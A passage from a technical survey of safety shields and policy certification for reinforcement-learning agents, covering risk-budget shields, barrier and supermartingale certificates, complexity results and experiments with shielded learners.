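A shield can still keep one of the two properties by making a fixed assumption about the paths it does not observe. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible on all of them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk on the observed path and approves a choice as long as

Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)) ≤ ν − V(s₀).

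Here dₖ is the possibly random choice in state sₖ, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the path that led there. On the flight with two junctions, the right side is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.09 and passes. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, for a total of 0.171, so the shield blocks it. If the drone takes the detour at the first junction instead, the total is still zero, so the second shortcut passes. The optimistic shield handles this flight correctly because the flight's only branches are crashes, after which the drone has no more choices to make.

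It fails in the gust example. Flying on in the east adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit, and the same is true in the west. The shield therefore approves both, and the drone is certain to crash. The probability of a crash can also exceed the threshold by much more. If the gust could carry the drone to any of 100 places with equal probability, flying on in each would add only 0.01, so a shield with ν at 1 per cent would permit a policy that always crashes.

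Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield leaves every safe policy unchanged. The choices it has permitted on the observed path always fit at least one safe policy, so it intervenes once the path alone is enough to prove that the policy is unsafe. However, some policies remain unsafe even with the shield.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy acts as dangerously as possible on all other paths. It adds up how much the observed choices have reduced the worst possible risk, and permits a risky choice only if the total reduction brings that risk down to ν or below. On the flight with two junctions, the worst possible risk is 0.271, so the drone needs a reduction of 0.071. A detour at the first junction lowers this risk by 0.081, to 0.19, so the drone may then take the shortcut at the second. A shortcut at the first junction does not reduce it, so the shield blocks that shortcut,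 even if the policy would have taken the detour at the second.

This shield makes every policy safe but interferes with some that were already safe. It intervenes only if the observed choices fit at least one unsafe policy, but they usually do, so this condition restricts it little. In the example with the gust, it never lets the drone fly on. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, it permitted the same actions as a shield for absolute safety.

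### Saturated shields and when to update them

In the example with the gust, a safe shield could let the drone fly on in the east, as long as it always made the drone land in the west. The reverse would also be safe. The shield could also split the risk by letting the drone fly on with probability up to p in the east and up to 1 − p in the west, because the total risk would be at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it makes every policy safe and could not permit any more policies without losing that property.

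A saturated shield permits at least everything that the pessimistic shield permits, but it still blocks some safe policies. Designers have to choose which ones to block, and they can't make that choice on safety alone. Combining the permissions of all the saturated shields for an MDP produces exactly the optimistic shield. This is why the optimistic shield can be unsafe even though each saturated shield permits only safe policies.

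Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold, but the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no way to compute one. They therefore build shields that approach saturation step by step. The procedure starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and goes through a log of situations and proposed choices. It adds each choice to the shield if the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield would permit still has a risk of at most ν. The resulting shield depends on the order of the log. If the log first shows the drone flying on in the east, the shield permits this and must later refuse the same choice in the west.

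The shield can also grow while the agent is in use, but only between runs, because growing during a run can let an unsafe policy through. Heck and colleagues show this with the five-state MDP. Suppose the shield starts each flight in its strictest form and checks whether it can add each choice as soon as the agent proposes it. When the gust carries the drone east, the shield adds the choice to fly on there, because the worst permitted risk is then only 0.5. When the gust carries the drone west, the shield adds the choice to fly on there for the same reason. Every version of the shield is safe by itself, yet the shield never blocks the policy that always flies on, which is certain to crash. The gust determines which version is in force, so both permissions take effect even though no single safe shield could contain both.

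An update between runs avoids this because the new version is fixed before the gust blows. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may permit it in a later run. The guarantee then covers each run separately, so if ν is 1 per cent and every run uses its full allowance, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is again about 63 per cent.

A shield can also work without memory of the run, which makes it smaller and lets it learn from less data. On the flight with two junctions, such a shield has no record of whether the drone took the first shortcut. To be safe, it can guarantee permission for only one of the two shortcuts from the start.

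### Making the agent declare its future risk

The simplest way to limit a run's total risk is to divide the allowed total among the steps in advance, as Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield allows. *RECREG* (2026) proves that this also works for an endless run, provided that the shares add up to no more than the total and that using only the fallback policy from the start would keep the risk within that limit. The shares can vary between steps but must shrink towards zero. If each step receives half of what remains of a total of 1 per cent, the tenth step may accept a risk of only about one in 100,000. As the shares shrink, the agent depends more and more on its fallback policy.

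Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent divide the risk itself. The agent starts with a budget of ν. With each action, it declares what its budget will be in every state that might come next. The shield accepts the action and the declaration if they meet two conditions:

- **The budget for each state is at least the lowest risk achievable from there.** For a forbidden state, this risk is 1.
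- **The average of the declared budgets is at most the current budget.** The average gives each next state its probability as a weight.

The second condition keeps the expected budget from ever rising above ν. A forbidden state always has a budget of 1, so the probability of reaching one cannot exceed ν either, and every policy that follows these rules is safe.

In the example with the gust, the drone starts with a budget of 0.5. It can declare a budget of 1 for the east and 0 for the west, which lets it fly on in the east but requires it to land in the west, or it can declare the reverse. On the flight with two junctions, the first shortcut uses 0.1 of the budget of 0.2 for the possible crash and leaves (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.11, for the second junction. A second shortcut would need 0.19, so the shield lets the drone take it with a probability of at most about 12 per cent. If the drone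 takes a detour at the first junction instead, the full 0.2 is left and the shield allows the shortcut at the second.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove, for their 2026 version with uncertain transition probabilities, that the shield can admit every safe policy under mild conditions. When the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, a safe policy can pass if the risk declared for each possible next state is the policy's true risk from that state, because these risks average out to its present risk, which is within the budget.

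This result is compatible with Heck and colleagues' theorem because the shield now receives more information. A declared budget for the west is a commitment about a path that the drone may never take. However, the agent has to supply these commitments. A learner can learn to choose them along with its actions, but if a finished policy outputs only actions, someone has to calculate them. This requires working out the policy's own future risks, which a certifier would also have to do.

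The first condition also requires calculating the lowest achievable risk carefully. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches this number from below, so stopping it early gives a value too low to support the guarantee. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall therefore use variants that produce a reliable upper bound.

*ProSh* (2025) adapts the idea to agents without a known model, but its guarantees are approximate and apply to expected discounted cost. Discounting gives later harm less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a harm of cost 1 certain to occur at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the expected discounted cost. A tight limit on discounted cost can therefore permit a high probability of eventual harm.

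### Probabilistic controlled invariant sets

Control theorists have also adapted controlled invariant sets to allow a small risk. Hashimoto and colleagues call a set of allowed states an (N, ε)-probabilistic controlled invariant set if, from each of its states, some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. When the probabilities are known, a version of the deletion procedure finds the largest such set. Each round removes the states from which no policy can keep the system inside the current set for N steps with the required probability.

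An agent can choose freely among the approved actions at every step when safety must be absolute, but not when the allowed probability of failure, ε, is above zero. Hashimoto and colleagues list, for each step, the actions for which some continuation would keep the system in the set for the remaining steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They warn that the N-step guarantee no longer holds if the agent freely combines actions from different lists.

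In the flight with two junctions, let N be 3 and ε be 0.2. Each shortcut qualifies because the drone can follow it with the safest continuation and avoid a crash with probability 0.81. A drone that takes both shortcuts avoids a crash with probability only 0.729. To keep the guarantee, the shield has to ensure a compatible continuation, for example by making the drone take the safest actions after its first shortcut.

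Even with a suitable policy, the guarantee weakens when the run is longer than N steps. Suppose that from any state in a set, some policy keeps the system in the set for 100 steps with probability at least 0.99. If the system is still in the set after those steps, the agent can start another policy with the same guarantee. Repeating this for 10,000 steps guarantees safety only with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A set with N = 1 can serve directly as an action check, but its risk ε applies to every step.

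Estimating the set from data introduces a second kind of uncertainty. Hashimoto and colleagues' method gives a cautious estimate with a chosen level of confidence, but only for a set fixed before anyone looks at the data. A search that tries many sets on the same data may select one that looks safe only by chance. They therefore find a candidate set using one dataset and test it on an independent one. The shield uses the new set only if it passes.

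*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) uses sets where a fixed controller keeps the system inside forever with probability at least α. If a backup policy brings the system into such a set, a calculation over finitely many steps can cover the whole future under that policy. The result applies to one decision to follow the backup policy from then on. A filter that only requires the backup policy to succeed with probability α after each action can approve a series of actions whose total risk is too high. For example, both of the drone's shortcuts would pass with α = 0.8.

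Such sets do not exist for every system. According to *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the systems it studies are certain to leave the safe set eventually if random disturbances have no upper limit. If the chance of leaving is at least c > 0 at every step, the probability of staying inside for T steps is at most (1 − c)ᵀ, which approaches zero as T grows. The paper therefore defines safety over a limited number of steps. A guarantee without a time limit requires the chance of leaving at each step to fall towards zero, as it does for a car parked where nothing can hit it.

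## Certifying a whole policy in advance, its cost and the flexibility it gives up

An action check that tolerates some risk requires an assumption about what the agent would have done on paths it never took. A certifier doesn't need that assumption because it has the complete policy. A fixed policy leaves the agent no choices, so the certifier only has to work out where the environment can take the agent.

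### Exploring every reachable state

If the system has finitely many states, a program called a model checker can certify the policy by exhaustive search. It begins with the starting states, looks up the policy's action in each, adds every state that may follow, and continues until it finds no new ones. The policy is safe if none of these states is forbidden. If the policy's action depends on the past, the state must also include the policy's memory.

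The car's fastest safe trip to the wall passes through nine states, from (15, 0) to a standstill at (0, 0), so nine lookups are enough to prove that a policy making this trip never crashes. The deletion procedure for the viable set has to examine all 96 combinations of 16 distances and six speeds. However, the nine-state proof covers only a car that starts at (15, 0).

When outcomes have known probabilities, the model checker computes the risk. Let x(s) be the probability of an eventual violation from state s under the policy π. It is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 in a state from which the policy can never reach one. Everywhere else,

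x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. This gives one linear equation per state. On the drone's flight with two junctions, consider the policy that takes the first shortcut and then the detour. Its risk is 0.1 at the second junction and 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 at the first, so it passes a limit of 0.2, although the pessimistic shield blocks it.

The model checker runs the neural network once in each reachable state, so the network adds no special difficulty, but there can be too many states to check. Ten variables with 100 levels each have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need about 3,000 years. Fixing the policy helps if it confines the system to a small part of these combinations, but wind or traffic can spread the reachable states over most of them.

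### Bounding the outputs of a neural network

Positions and speeds are usually continuous, so the certifier has to reason about whole sets of states. One method starts with a box that contains every starting state. It bounds the controller's output over that box, uses the equations of motion to find a second box that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each later step. If no box contains a forbidden state, the policy is safe for the number of steps computed. If a new box also lies inside the earlier ones, the system can never leave those boxes, so the policy is safe forever.

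Loose bounds make the boxes grow until they include forbidden states that the system would never reach. Many networks consist of ReLU nodes (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a small network that computes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) always outputs 1 when x is between 0 and 1. A method that bounds each node separately gives a range of 1 to 2 for the first term and 0 to 1 for the second, so its range for the output is 0 to 2. These errors add up from layer to layer and from step to step.

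Splitting the range of x in half narrows the result to between 0.5 and 1.5. But in ten dimensions, halving every side of a box produces 1,024 smaller boxes. Linear bound propagation needs less splitting because it bounds each node with linear functions of x instead of fixed numbers. In the example, it subtracts x from x + 1 and gets exactly 1.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without following the system step by step. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, together with three constants γ ≤ δ < η. Let f(x, a) be the state that follows action a in state x. For a fixed policy π, the certificate must satisfy three inequalities:

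- **B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state x.** This rules out a run that begins outside the region where B is at most δ.
- **B(x) ≥ η for every forbidden state x.** This rules out a forbidden state inside that region.
- **If B(x) ≤ δ, then B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ δ.** This rules out a step that leaves the region.

A run that meets all three conditions starts inside the region and stays there, so it never reaches a forbidden state. The third inequality must hold for every possible disturbance. The signs are reversed from the earlier section, where the control barrier function h was positive inside the safe set.

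For the car under full braking, B = v(v − 1)/2 − d is a barrier certificate with γ = δ = 0 and η = 1. It covers every starting state from which the car has enough room to stop. In a forbidden state, d is at most −1, so B is at least 1. When a moving car brakes, its braking distance and its distance to the wall both shrink by v − 1, so B stays the same. A policy that accelerates from (9, 3) to (5, 4) violates the third inequality because B rises from −6 to 1.

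Every safe policy has a barrier certificate, because we can set B to 0 in each state the policy can reach and to 1 everywhere else. But constructing this function requires already knowing the reachable states, so the practical task is to find a function simple enough to check.

Engineers can search for a polynomial B, which generally works only if the equations of motion are polynomials too. They can also train a neural network to serve as B by penalising it wherever it violates an inequality. Low penalties at a million sampled states do not prove that the inequalities hold between those states, so a separate program has to verify the trained network. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, identify this verification as the main computational bottleneck. Their functions satisfy a weaker third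 condition, which requires only that some available control keep the system in the region. The functions therefore certify a controlled invariant set without specifying a policy.

### Supermartingales, for systems that keep some risk

When random disturbances have no firm limit, bad luck can carry the system out of almost any region, so the third inequality is too strict. Certifiers can instead use a supermartingale, a quantity that may rise or fall but never rises on average. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, apply this to policies that must reach a goal with probability at least ρ without entering a forbidden state first. The certificate is a function V that is never negative and meets three conditions:

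- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) in every forbidden state.
- In every state outside the goal where V(x) is below 1/(1 − ρ), the expected value of V after the policy's next action is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

For ρ = 0.99, V is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in a forbidden state. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only games that do not favour him has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever holding £100. By the same argument, the risk of a violation is at most 1 per cent, however long the run lasts. Because V cannot keep falling by ε on average without becoming negative, the run must eventually reach the goal or a state where V is at least 100.

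Multiplying V by 1 − ρ gives a risk budget like those in Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall's shield. It starts at no more than the permitted risk, is at least 1 in a forbidden state and never rises on average. Their agent declares its budgets while it runs, whereas a certifier computes one for every state beforehand.

In a continuous space, the verifier tests the centres of small cells and requires V to fall by an extra margin at each. The margin equals the cell size times a constant that depends on how steeply V, the policy and the equations of motion can change between nearby states. This takes a lot of computation when the required probability is high. For ρ = 99.9999 per cent, V must rise from 1 to 1,000,000 between the starting states and the forbidden ones, so the cells have to be tiny. Badings and colleagues use the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8,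 and they have certified policies at this level.

Their procedure takes a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning and alternates between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network to meet the conditions. The verifier either proves that they hold for all states or returns counterexamples, which the learner uses to improve both the network and the policy. The certified policy may therefore differ from the one the engineers started with. If the procedure runs out of time, the policy may still be safe, because a certificate may exist that the learner did not find. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) poses the same problem of learning a controller together with its certificate, for systems continuously disturbed by noise.

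### What the complexity results cover

For a system given as an explicit list of states, checking a policy takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions. Computing a shield against absolute violations takes time proportional to the size of its safety game. Both the list and the game grow exponentially with the number of variables, so neither method has an advantage in this respect.

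Splitting a problem into parts can avoid much of this growth. Brorholt and colleagues study a line of cars, where ten cars have ten speeds and nine gaps. If speeds run from −10 to 20 and gaps from 0 to 200 in whole units, the line has more than 10³⁵ states. A shield for one car covers only three of these variables, or about 190,000 states. In their case studies, computing separate shields took seconds instead of hours. Certifiers can divide a proof in the same way if the parts interact in a simple enough pattern.

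When a system is given as a compact description, such as a circuit, instead of a list of states, verifying one policy can in theory be easier than finding out whether a safe one exists. Deciding whether a compactly described policy can reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only moderately with the size of the description, but every known method may take exponential time. Deciding whether some policy is safe against an opponent is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case.

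Neural networks make certification harder. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. To test a safety property, a certifier chooses constraints that describe a violation, so any solution is a counterexample. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst case.

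Their proof turns a logic puzzle, known as 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses with three terms each, and a solution must make at least one term in every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when a clause has at least one true term and 0 when it has none. A single ReLU node can compute the maximum. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total is n exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. A few extra nodes force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

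This result covers a single run of the network from input to output, not the closed loop, in which each action changes the next input. If the equations of motion are linear, a certifier can represent 20 steps as one network containing 20 copies of the controller, so a controller with 300 ReLU nodes becomes a network with 6,000. The result is also about the worst case. A solver that tried both states of every node in a 300-ReLU network would face 2³⁰⁰ cases, but Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the nodes.

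Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with discrete switches. Thomas Henzinger and his colleagues proved in 1995 that no algorithm can take any such system and always finish with the right answer about whether it ever reaches a forbidden state. This is true even of quite simple classes whose variables change at constant rates, because such systems can simulate any computer program. A certifier can still prove that a particular system is safe, and a valid barrier certificate is a proof however the engineer found it.

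The same kind of limit applies to shields. Realizability is undecidable for the unrestricted rules that Kim and colleagues exclude, but decidable for their restricted class, just as reachability is decidable for some restricted hybrid systems.

### How large a certified system can be

Size can mean the size of the network or the number of state variables, and a method that handles large networks may fail with a dozen variables. In the early 2010s, dedicated tools could verify networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified prototype networks with 300 ReLU nodes, designed for avoiding aircraft collisions.

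In 2025, Vertovec and colleagues verified a control barrier function with 512 hidden nodes in 145 seconds on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. Their method combines linear bounds with repeated splitting of the state space. On their easiest benchmark, it verified a network with two layers of 64 nodes in less than two seconds, while a solver that works with the exact formulas needed more than ten minutes. On another benchmark, a network of the same size took 36 minutes because the program examined about three million regions. Verification time can therefore depend more on the number of regions than on the size of the network.

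In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in an average of 787 seconds and a road network with 1,000 state variables in 542 seconds. Two other methods certified a predator–prey model with two variables but failed to certify the three-variable version within 12 hours. The new method took about ten seconds with 100 variables.

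It achieves this by covering only monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The forbidden set must also be upper-closed, meaning that raising any variable in a forbidden state gives another forbidden state. Traffic density can meet both conditions, since more cars now never mean fewer later, and adding cars to an overcrowded road leaves it overcrowded. The car under full braking also meets them if its state is its speed and how far it has travelled towards the wall.

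Alavi and colleagues prove that a safe system of this kind always has a barrier certificate that is itself monotone. This makes the third inequality easy to check over a whole box of states. Let x⁻ be the corner with the lowest values and x⁺ the corner with the highest. It is enough to show that

if B(x⁻) ≤ δ, then B(f(x⁺, π(x⁺))) ≤ δ,

provided that the policy is monotone as well. If any state x in the box has B(x) ≤ δ, then B(x⁻) is no higher, so the test applies. The state that follows x is no higher in any variable than the one that follows x⁺, so its B is at most δ too. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, but this test needs only two of them. The proof for the oscillators took 13,666 simulator queries, hardly more than one per variable.

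The policy and the certificate can be trained together, and once the total penalty reaches zero, all the boxes pass and the proof is complete. The guarantee depends on knowing in advance that the system is monotone, because the method uses only the simulator's outputs. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system fits inside a larger monotone one. But the larger system usually allows more behaviour than the original, so the proof can fail even if the original is safe. These sizes therefore do not carry over to robots or vehicles in general.

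### What a fixed policy makes possible

A look-ahead check can keep any proposer safe, but it cannot make the proposer reach its goal. A supermartingale certificate can prove that the agent reaches its goal with high probability and avoids violations on the way.

A certified policy needs no safety component while it runs. A shield must receive the current state, check the proposed action in time and have a replacement ready, and any of these steps can fail. With a certificate, the heavy computation is done before deployment. The designers must still show that the model is accurate and that the deployed program is the one they verified.

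### What retraining, search and self-modification undo

Retraining a certified policy voids the proof, because even a small change to the network's weights can change the action it chooses in some state. A reinforcement learner may revise its policy thousands of times, so a certificate for the final version gives no protection while the agent is still learning.

If an agent searches for plans while it runs, its policy is the entire search program. To certify that policy, engineers would have to prove something about every plan the search might return, including unfinished plans returned when time runs out. A longer time limit or a faster processor can change those plans. An agent that rewrites its own program has to justify its successor, the same problem suggester-verifier agents face.

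Which method takes less computing time therefore depends on how often the policy changes. Suppose a shield takes ten hours to compute and a certificate takes 15 minutes. Certifying 40 versions of the policy would take as long as computing the shield once, and the shield would cover all of them. Certification makes more sense for a controller that stays the same for years, especially if the shield would be too large to compute.

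### Using a certificate as an action check

Engineers can recover some flexibility by reusing the certificate after retraining. The first two barrier inequalities do not depend on the policy, so engineers only need to recheck the third. If the new policy satisfies it with the old B, they do not need to search for another certificate.

The third inequality can also be used to check single actions. From a state x with B(x) ≤ δ, the check approves an action a if B(f(x, a)) ≤ δ. The certified policy's action always passes, so the region where B(x) ≤ δ is controlled invariant, and the check keeps the system safe whatever proposes the actions. For the car, the certificate for full braking gives exactly the viable set. A certificate for a weaker policy may give a smaller region, in which case the check rejects more safe actions, as it does with a weak fallback.

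This also works when some risk is accepted. If the check allows an action only when V does not rise on average, V remains a supermartingale whatever the proposer does, and the total risk is at most 1 − ρ. If the check also requires the average fall of ε, every proposer reaches the goal with probability at least ρ.

The drawback is that the certified policy determines how the risk is divided. On the flight with two junctions, the policy that takes the first shortcut gives budgets of 0.19 at the first junction and 0.1 at the second. A check based on these budgets allows the first shortcut but always blocks the second, which would need 0.19. It therefore interferes with a drone whose policy is to take only the second shortcut, even though that policy is as safe as the certified one.

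### Certifying a set of policies

Another approach certifies many policies at once. A permissive controller can list several permitted actions for each state, with a proof that every policy choosing only from these lists is safe. A model checker tests the lists by calculating the highest risk an opponent could cause by choosing from them. If the drone may choose freely at the first junction but must take the detour at the second, the highest risk is 0.19. If it may choose freely at both, the highest risk is 0.271 and the lists fail.

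Engineers can then retrain the agent as often as they like, as long as the program offers it only the permitted actions. Heck and colleagues treat such controllers as a kind of shield that gives the agent its options before it chooses. The distinction between certificates and action checks therefore depends on how many policies the proof covers. If the rule allows some risk, engineers must choose which safe policies to include, as they do with saturated shields.

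Combining individually safe policies can also be dangerous, and certifying each one separately would not reveal the danger. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that permits two policies must also permit any policy that matches one or the other on each path. In the gust example, an agent that waits for the gust before choosing which of two safe policies to follow can fly on in both places, which makes a crash certain.

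### Distilling the policy into a simpler one

Engineers can also replace a network with a policy that is easier to analyse. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama's VIPER (2018) trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The tree applies a series of simple tests to the state, such as whether the speed is above 3, and each path through it ends in an action. VIPER runs the tree, records the states it reaches and trains it to choose the network's action in each. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences.

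A tree with 30 endpoints divides the state space into 30 regions with one fixed action in each, so the controller contributes only 30 cases to the proof instead of up to 2³⁰⁰. The certifier still has to analyse how the environment moves between these regions. The proof covers only the tree, so the tree has to run in place of the network. It may perform worse than the network, particularly if good actions depend on camera images or other inputs that simple questions cannot capture. After retraining the network, the engineers must distil a new tree and verify it, although each round takes less work.

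### Reusing a proof after a change

Sometimes the environment changes while the policy stays the same. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) consider a warehouse robot when an obstacle or a spill affects one known area in an unknown way. Existing methods would require computing a complete new certificate, which took about 919 seconds on average in their tests.

Their method keeps the old supermartingale V and treats the changed area as if entering it could be fatal. Outside the area nothing has changed, so V still falls on average there. Let m be the lowest value of V in the changed area. By the gambler's argument, the robot enters the area with probability at most 1/m, so the new guarantee is

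ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

If m is below 1, no guarantee remains. In one example, a robot had a certified probability of 0.88 of moving safely between two rooms. A change in a third room lowered the certified probability to 0.70, which corresponds to m of about 3.3. Lutz and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible with the same V unless the engineers know more about the change. The calculation took about a thousandth as much computation as a new certificate.

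A longer task can combine certified policies, one for each stage. After a change, a program can update every stage and look for the route with the highest remaining guarantee. In the nine-room warehouse, a change in one room reduced the guarantee for the original four-stage route to zero, but another route still had a guarantee of 0.88 · 0.84 · 0.75 · 0.62, or about 0.34. Dividing the task makes it easy to replace a single stage, but each additional stage lowers the overall guarantee.

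The theorem assumes a fixed policy. The same argument would cover a new policy that differs from the old one only in a known area, because the closed loop would behave as before outside that area. But retraining a neural network usually changes its output throughout the state space. The formula would then give no useful guarantee, because the changed area would include the starting states, where V is at most 1. Engineers would have to check the old certificate against the new policy everywhere. In Lutz and colleagues' tests with changed environments, starting from the old certificate was about ten times faster than starting from scratch.

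## Experiments with shielded learners and guarded language-model agents

The proofs in the earlier sections hold under stated conditions, but they don't establish how often an unproven check gets stuck, how much a working check reduces reward, or how long it takes to run. Researchers have measured all three for shields, mainly with learning agents in simulated worlds of modest size. For guards that supervise language-model agents, the first question is whether they look ahead at all.

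### How often an unproven check runs out of actions

Kim and colleagues measured how often their robot's shield got stuck when nobody had first proved that it couldn't. The robot must reach a target among obstacles without a map, using laser sensors that measure distances in 23 directions. Each episode has a new starting point, target and arrangement of obstacles. The shield combines collision rules with a rule against repeating recent movements.

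The loop rule's two settings are the number of past steps the shield stores and how finely it divides the possible actions into cells. Two continuous movements are almost never exactly equal, so the shield counts them as the same if they fall in the same cell. The researchers ran 500 episodes with each of nine combinations of settings and counted the episodes in which the shield found no permitted action.

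| Steps remembered | Action grid of 3 | Action grid of 5 | Action grid of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With a coarse grid, a single past movement rules out a large share of the robot's possible next actions, and these exclusions accumulate when the memory is long. With the worst combination of grid and memory length, the robot got stuck in 67 per cent of episodes.

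The combination of 100 steps and a grid of 30, mentioned earlier, never got stuck but failed the proof. At 95 per cent confidence, 500 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.7 per cent, so a robot making 1,000 trips a day could get stuck about seven times a day.

The proof procedure can err in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too cautious, because it also covers situations that the robot may never encounter. A rejection therefore shows only that the rules conflict in some situation, which the robot may never reach.

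A robot can also get stuck without being in a dead end, because the loop rule may have forbidden a harmless movement. The counts don't separate these cases from those in which every movement would have caused a collision. A designer could give the collision rules priority and let the robot break the loop rule in the harmless cases.

Some shields avoid getting stuck by always permitting the least dangerous action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that builds such shields for standard learning programs. These shields calculate the same risk for each action as a δ-shield does, but permit the actions whose risk is at or below a fixed threshold. If there are none, they permit the actions with the lowest risk, however high that risk is.

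They tested these shields in a grid world where an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and slips north or south with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent, the shielded learners fell into the lava only a few times and earned high rewards early. Learners without a shield eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell in throughout training. The results are averages over five training runs, published as curves without exact figures.

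A few falls are consistent with how the shield works. Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold, which they define as a limit on the risk of each action. These risks can add up over a whole run, as they did for the drone that took both shortcuts.

In a second grid world, a patrolling opponent tries to catch the agent. The threshold was zero, and the shield's model allowed the opponent to make the worst possible move at every step. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal quickly and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, so its reward stayed low. The shield improved the reward in this case because the learner did not have to discover how to escape.

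### What a shield costs in completed tasks

Whether a shield reduces an agent's success depends largely on how good the agent already is. Kim and colleagues compared five navigation policies, two of them fully trained, and ran each 100 times with each of five random seeds. The table gives the results for one expert and for a blinded policy, which is the same expert with its laser readings cut off to make it dangerous. Each row adds a component to the shield in the row above.

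| Shield | Expert: success | Expert: collision | Blinded: success | Blinded: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Collision rules | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Loop rule added | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Closest safe action chosen | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The collision rules did not reduce the expert's performance, but they turned only some of the blinded policy's crashes into successes. With these rules alone, 60 per cent of that policy's runs ended in neither a success nor a collision. The shield stopped the robot from hitting an obstacle but gave it no way around, so the robot moved back and forth in front of the obstacle until time ran out.

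The last row shows how much the choice of replacement matters. In the earlier rows, the shield replaces a blocked action with any action that meets the rules. In the last row, an optimiser looks for the permitted action whose turning speed is closest to the one the policy proposed. This raised the blinded policy's success from 0.47 to 0.69, a larger gain than the loop rule brought. If the optimiser takes too long, the shield uses any permitted action. Kim and colleagues list the time needed to find a replacement as an open problem for robots that must react in real time.

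They also tested four agents that cross a shared space and must keep a minimum distance from one another. Without a shield, the agents succeeded in 53 to 66 per cent of runs and broke the distance rule in 35 to 49 per cent. With the shield, they succeeded in 93 to 97 per cent and never broke the rule. The unshielded agents' training did not include the distance rule, so the experiment shows that a shield can enforce a rule missing from training, but not that it does better than training with the rule.

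For the navigation task, Kim and colleagues did compare against training. They used a method that adjusts the collision penalty while the agent learns, and selected the best five policies from 50 training runs. These policies still collided in 5 to 9 per cent of the tests. They describe the method as a marginal improvement over standard training, but their figures do not support this, because the two standard experts collided in 3 per cent of their runs and reached their targets about as often as the five policies did.

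This is the closest any experiment described here comes to comparing a check on actions with a change to the policy itself. But nobody had certified the penalised policies, and a certified policy would have had no collisions in the situations its proof covered, so these experiments can't show whether a shielded agent or a certified policy earns more reward on the same task. A fair comparison would also have to count the time needed to compute the shield and to prove the policy safe.

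### What a learner learns behind a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues published the first experiments on shielded learning in 2017. They tested shielding on a robot in two grid worlds, a simulated car driving around a block, the submarine game Seaquest and the hot-water tank. The shields they timed took about two seconds or less to compute, and the shielded learners earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

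The benefit of shielding varied with the task. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. This prevented all violations of the two rules but left the score unchanged. In the water tank, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

How the shield corrected the learner also affected the result. In one grid world, some learners proposed a single action at each step and others proposed three in order of preference. Some received a penalty when the shield corrected them. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the shortest route. A penalty can therefore teach a learner to avoid more than it needs to.

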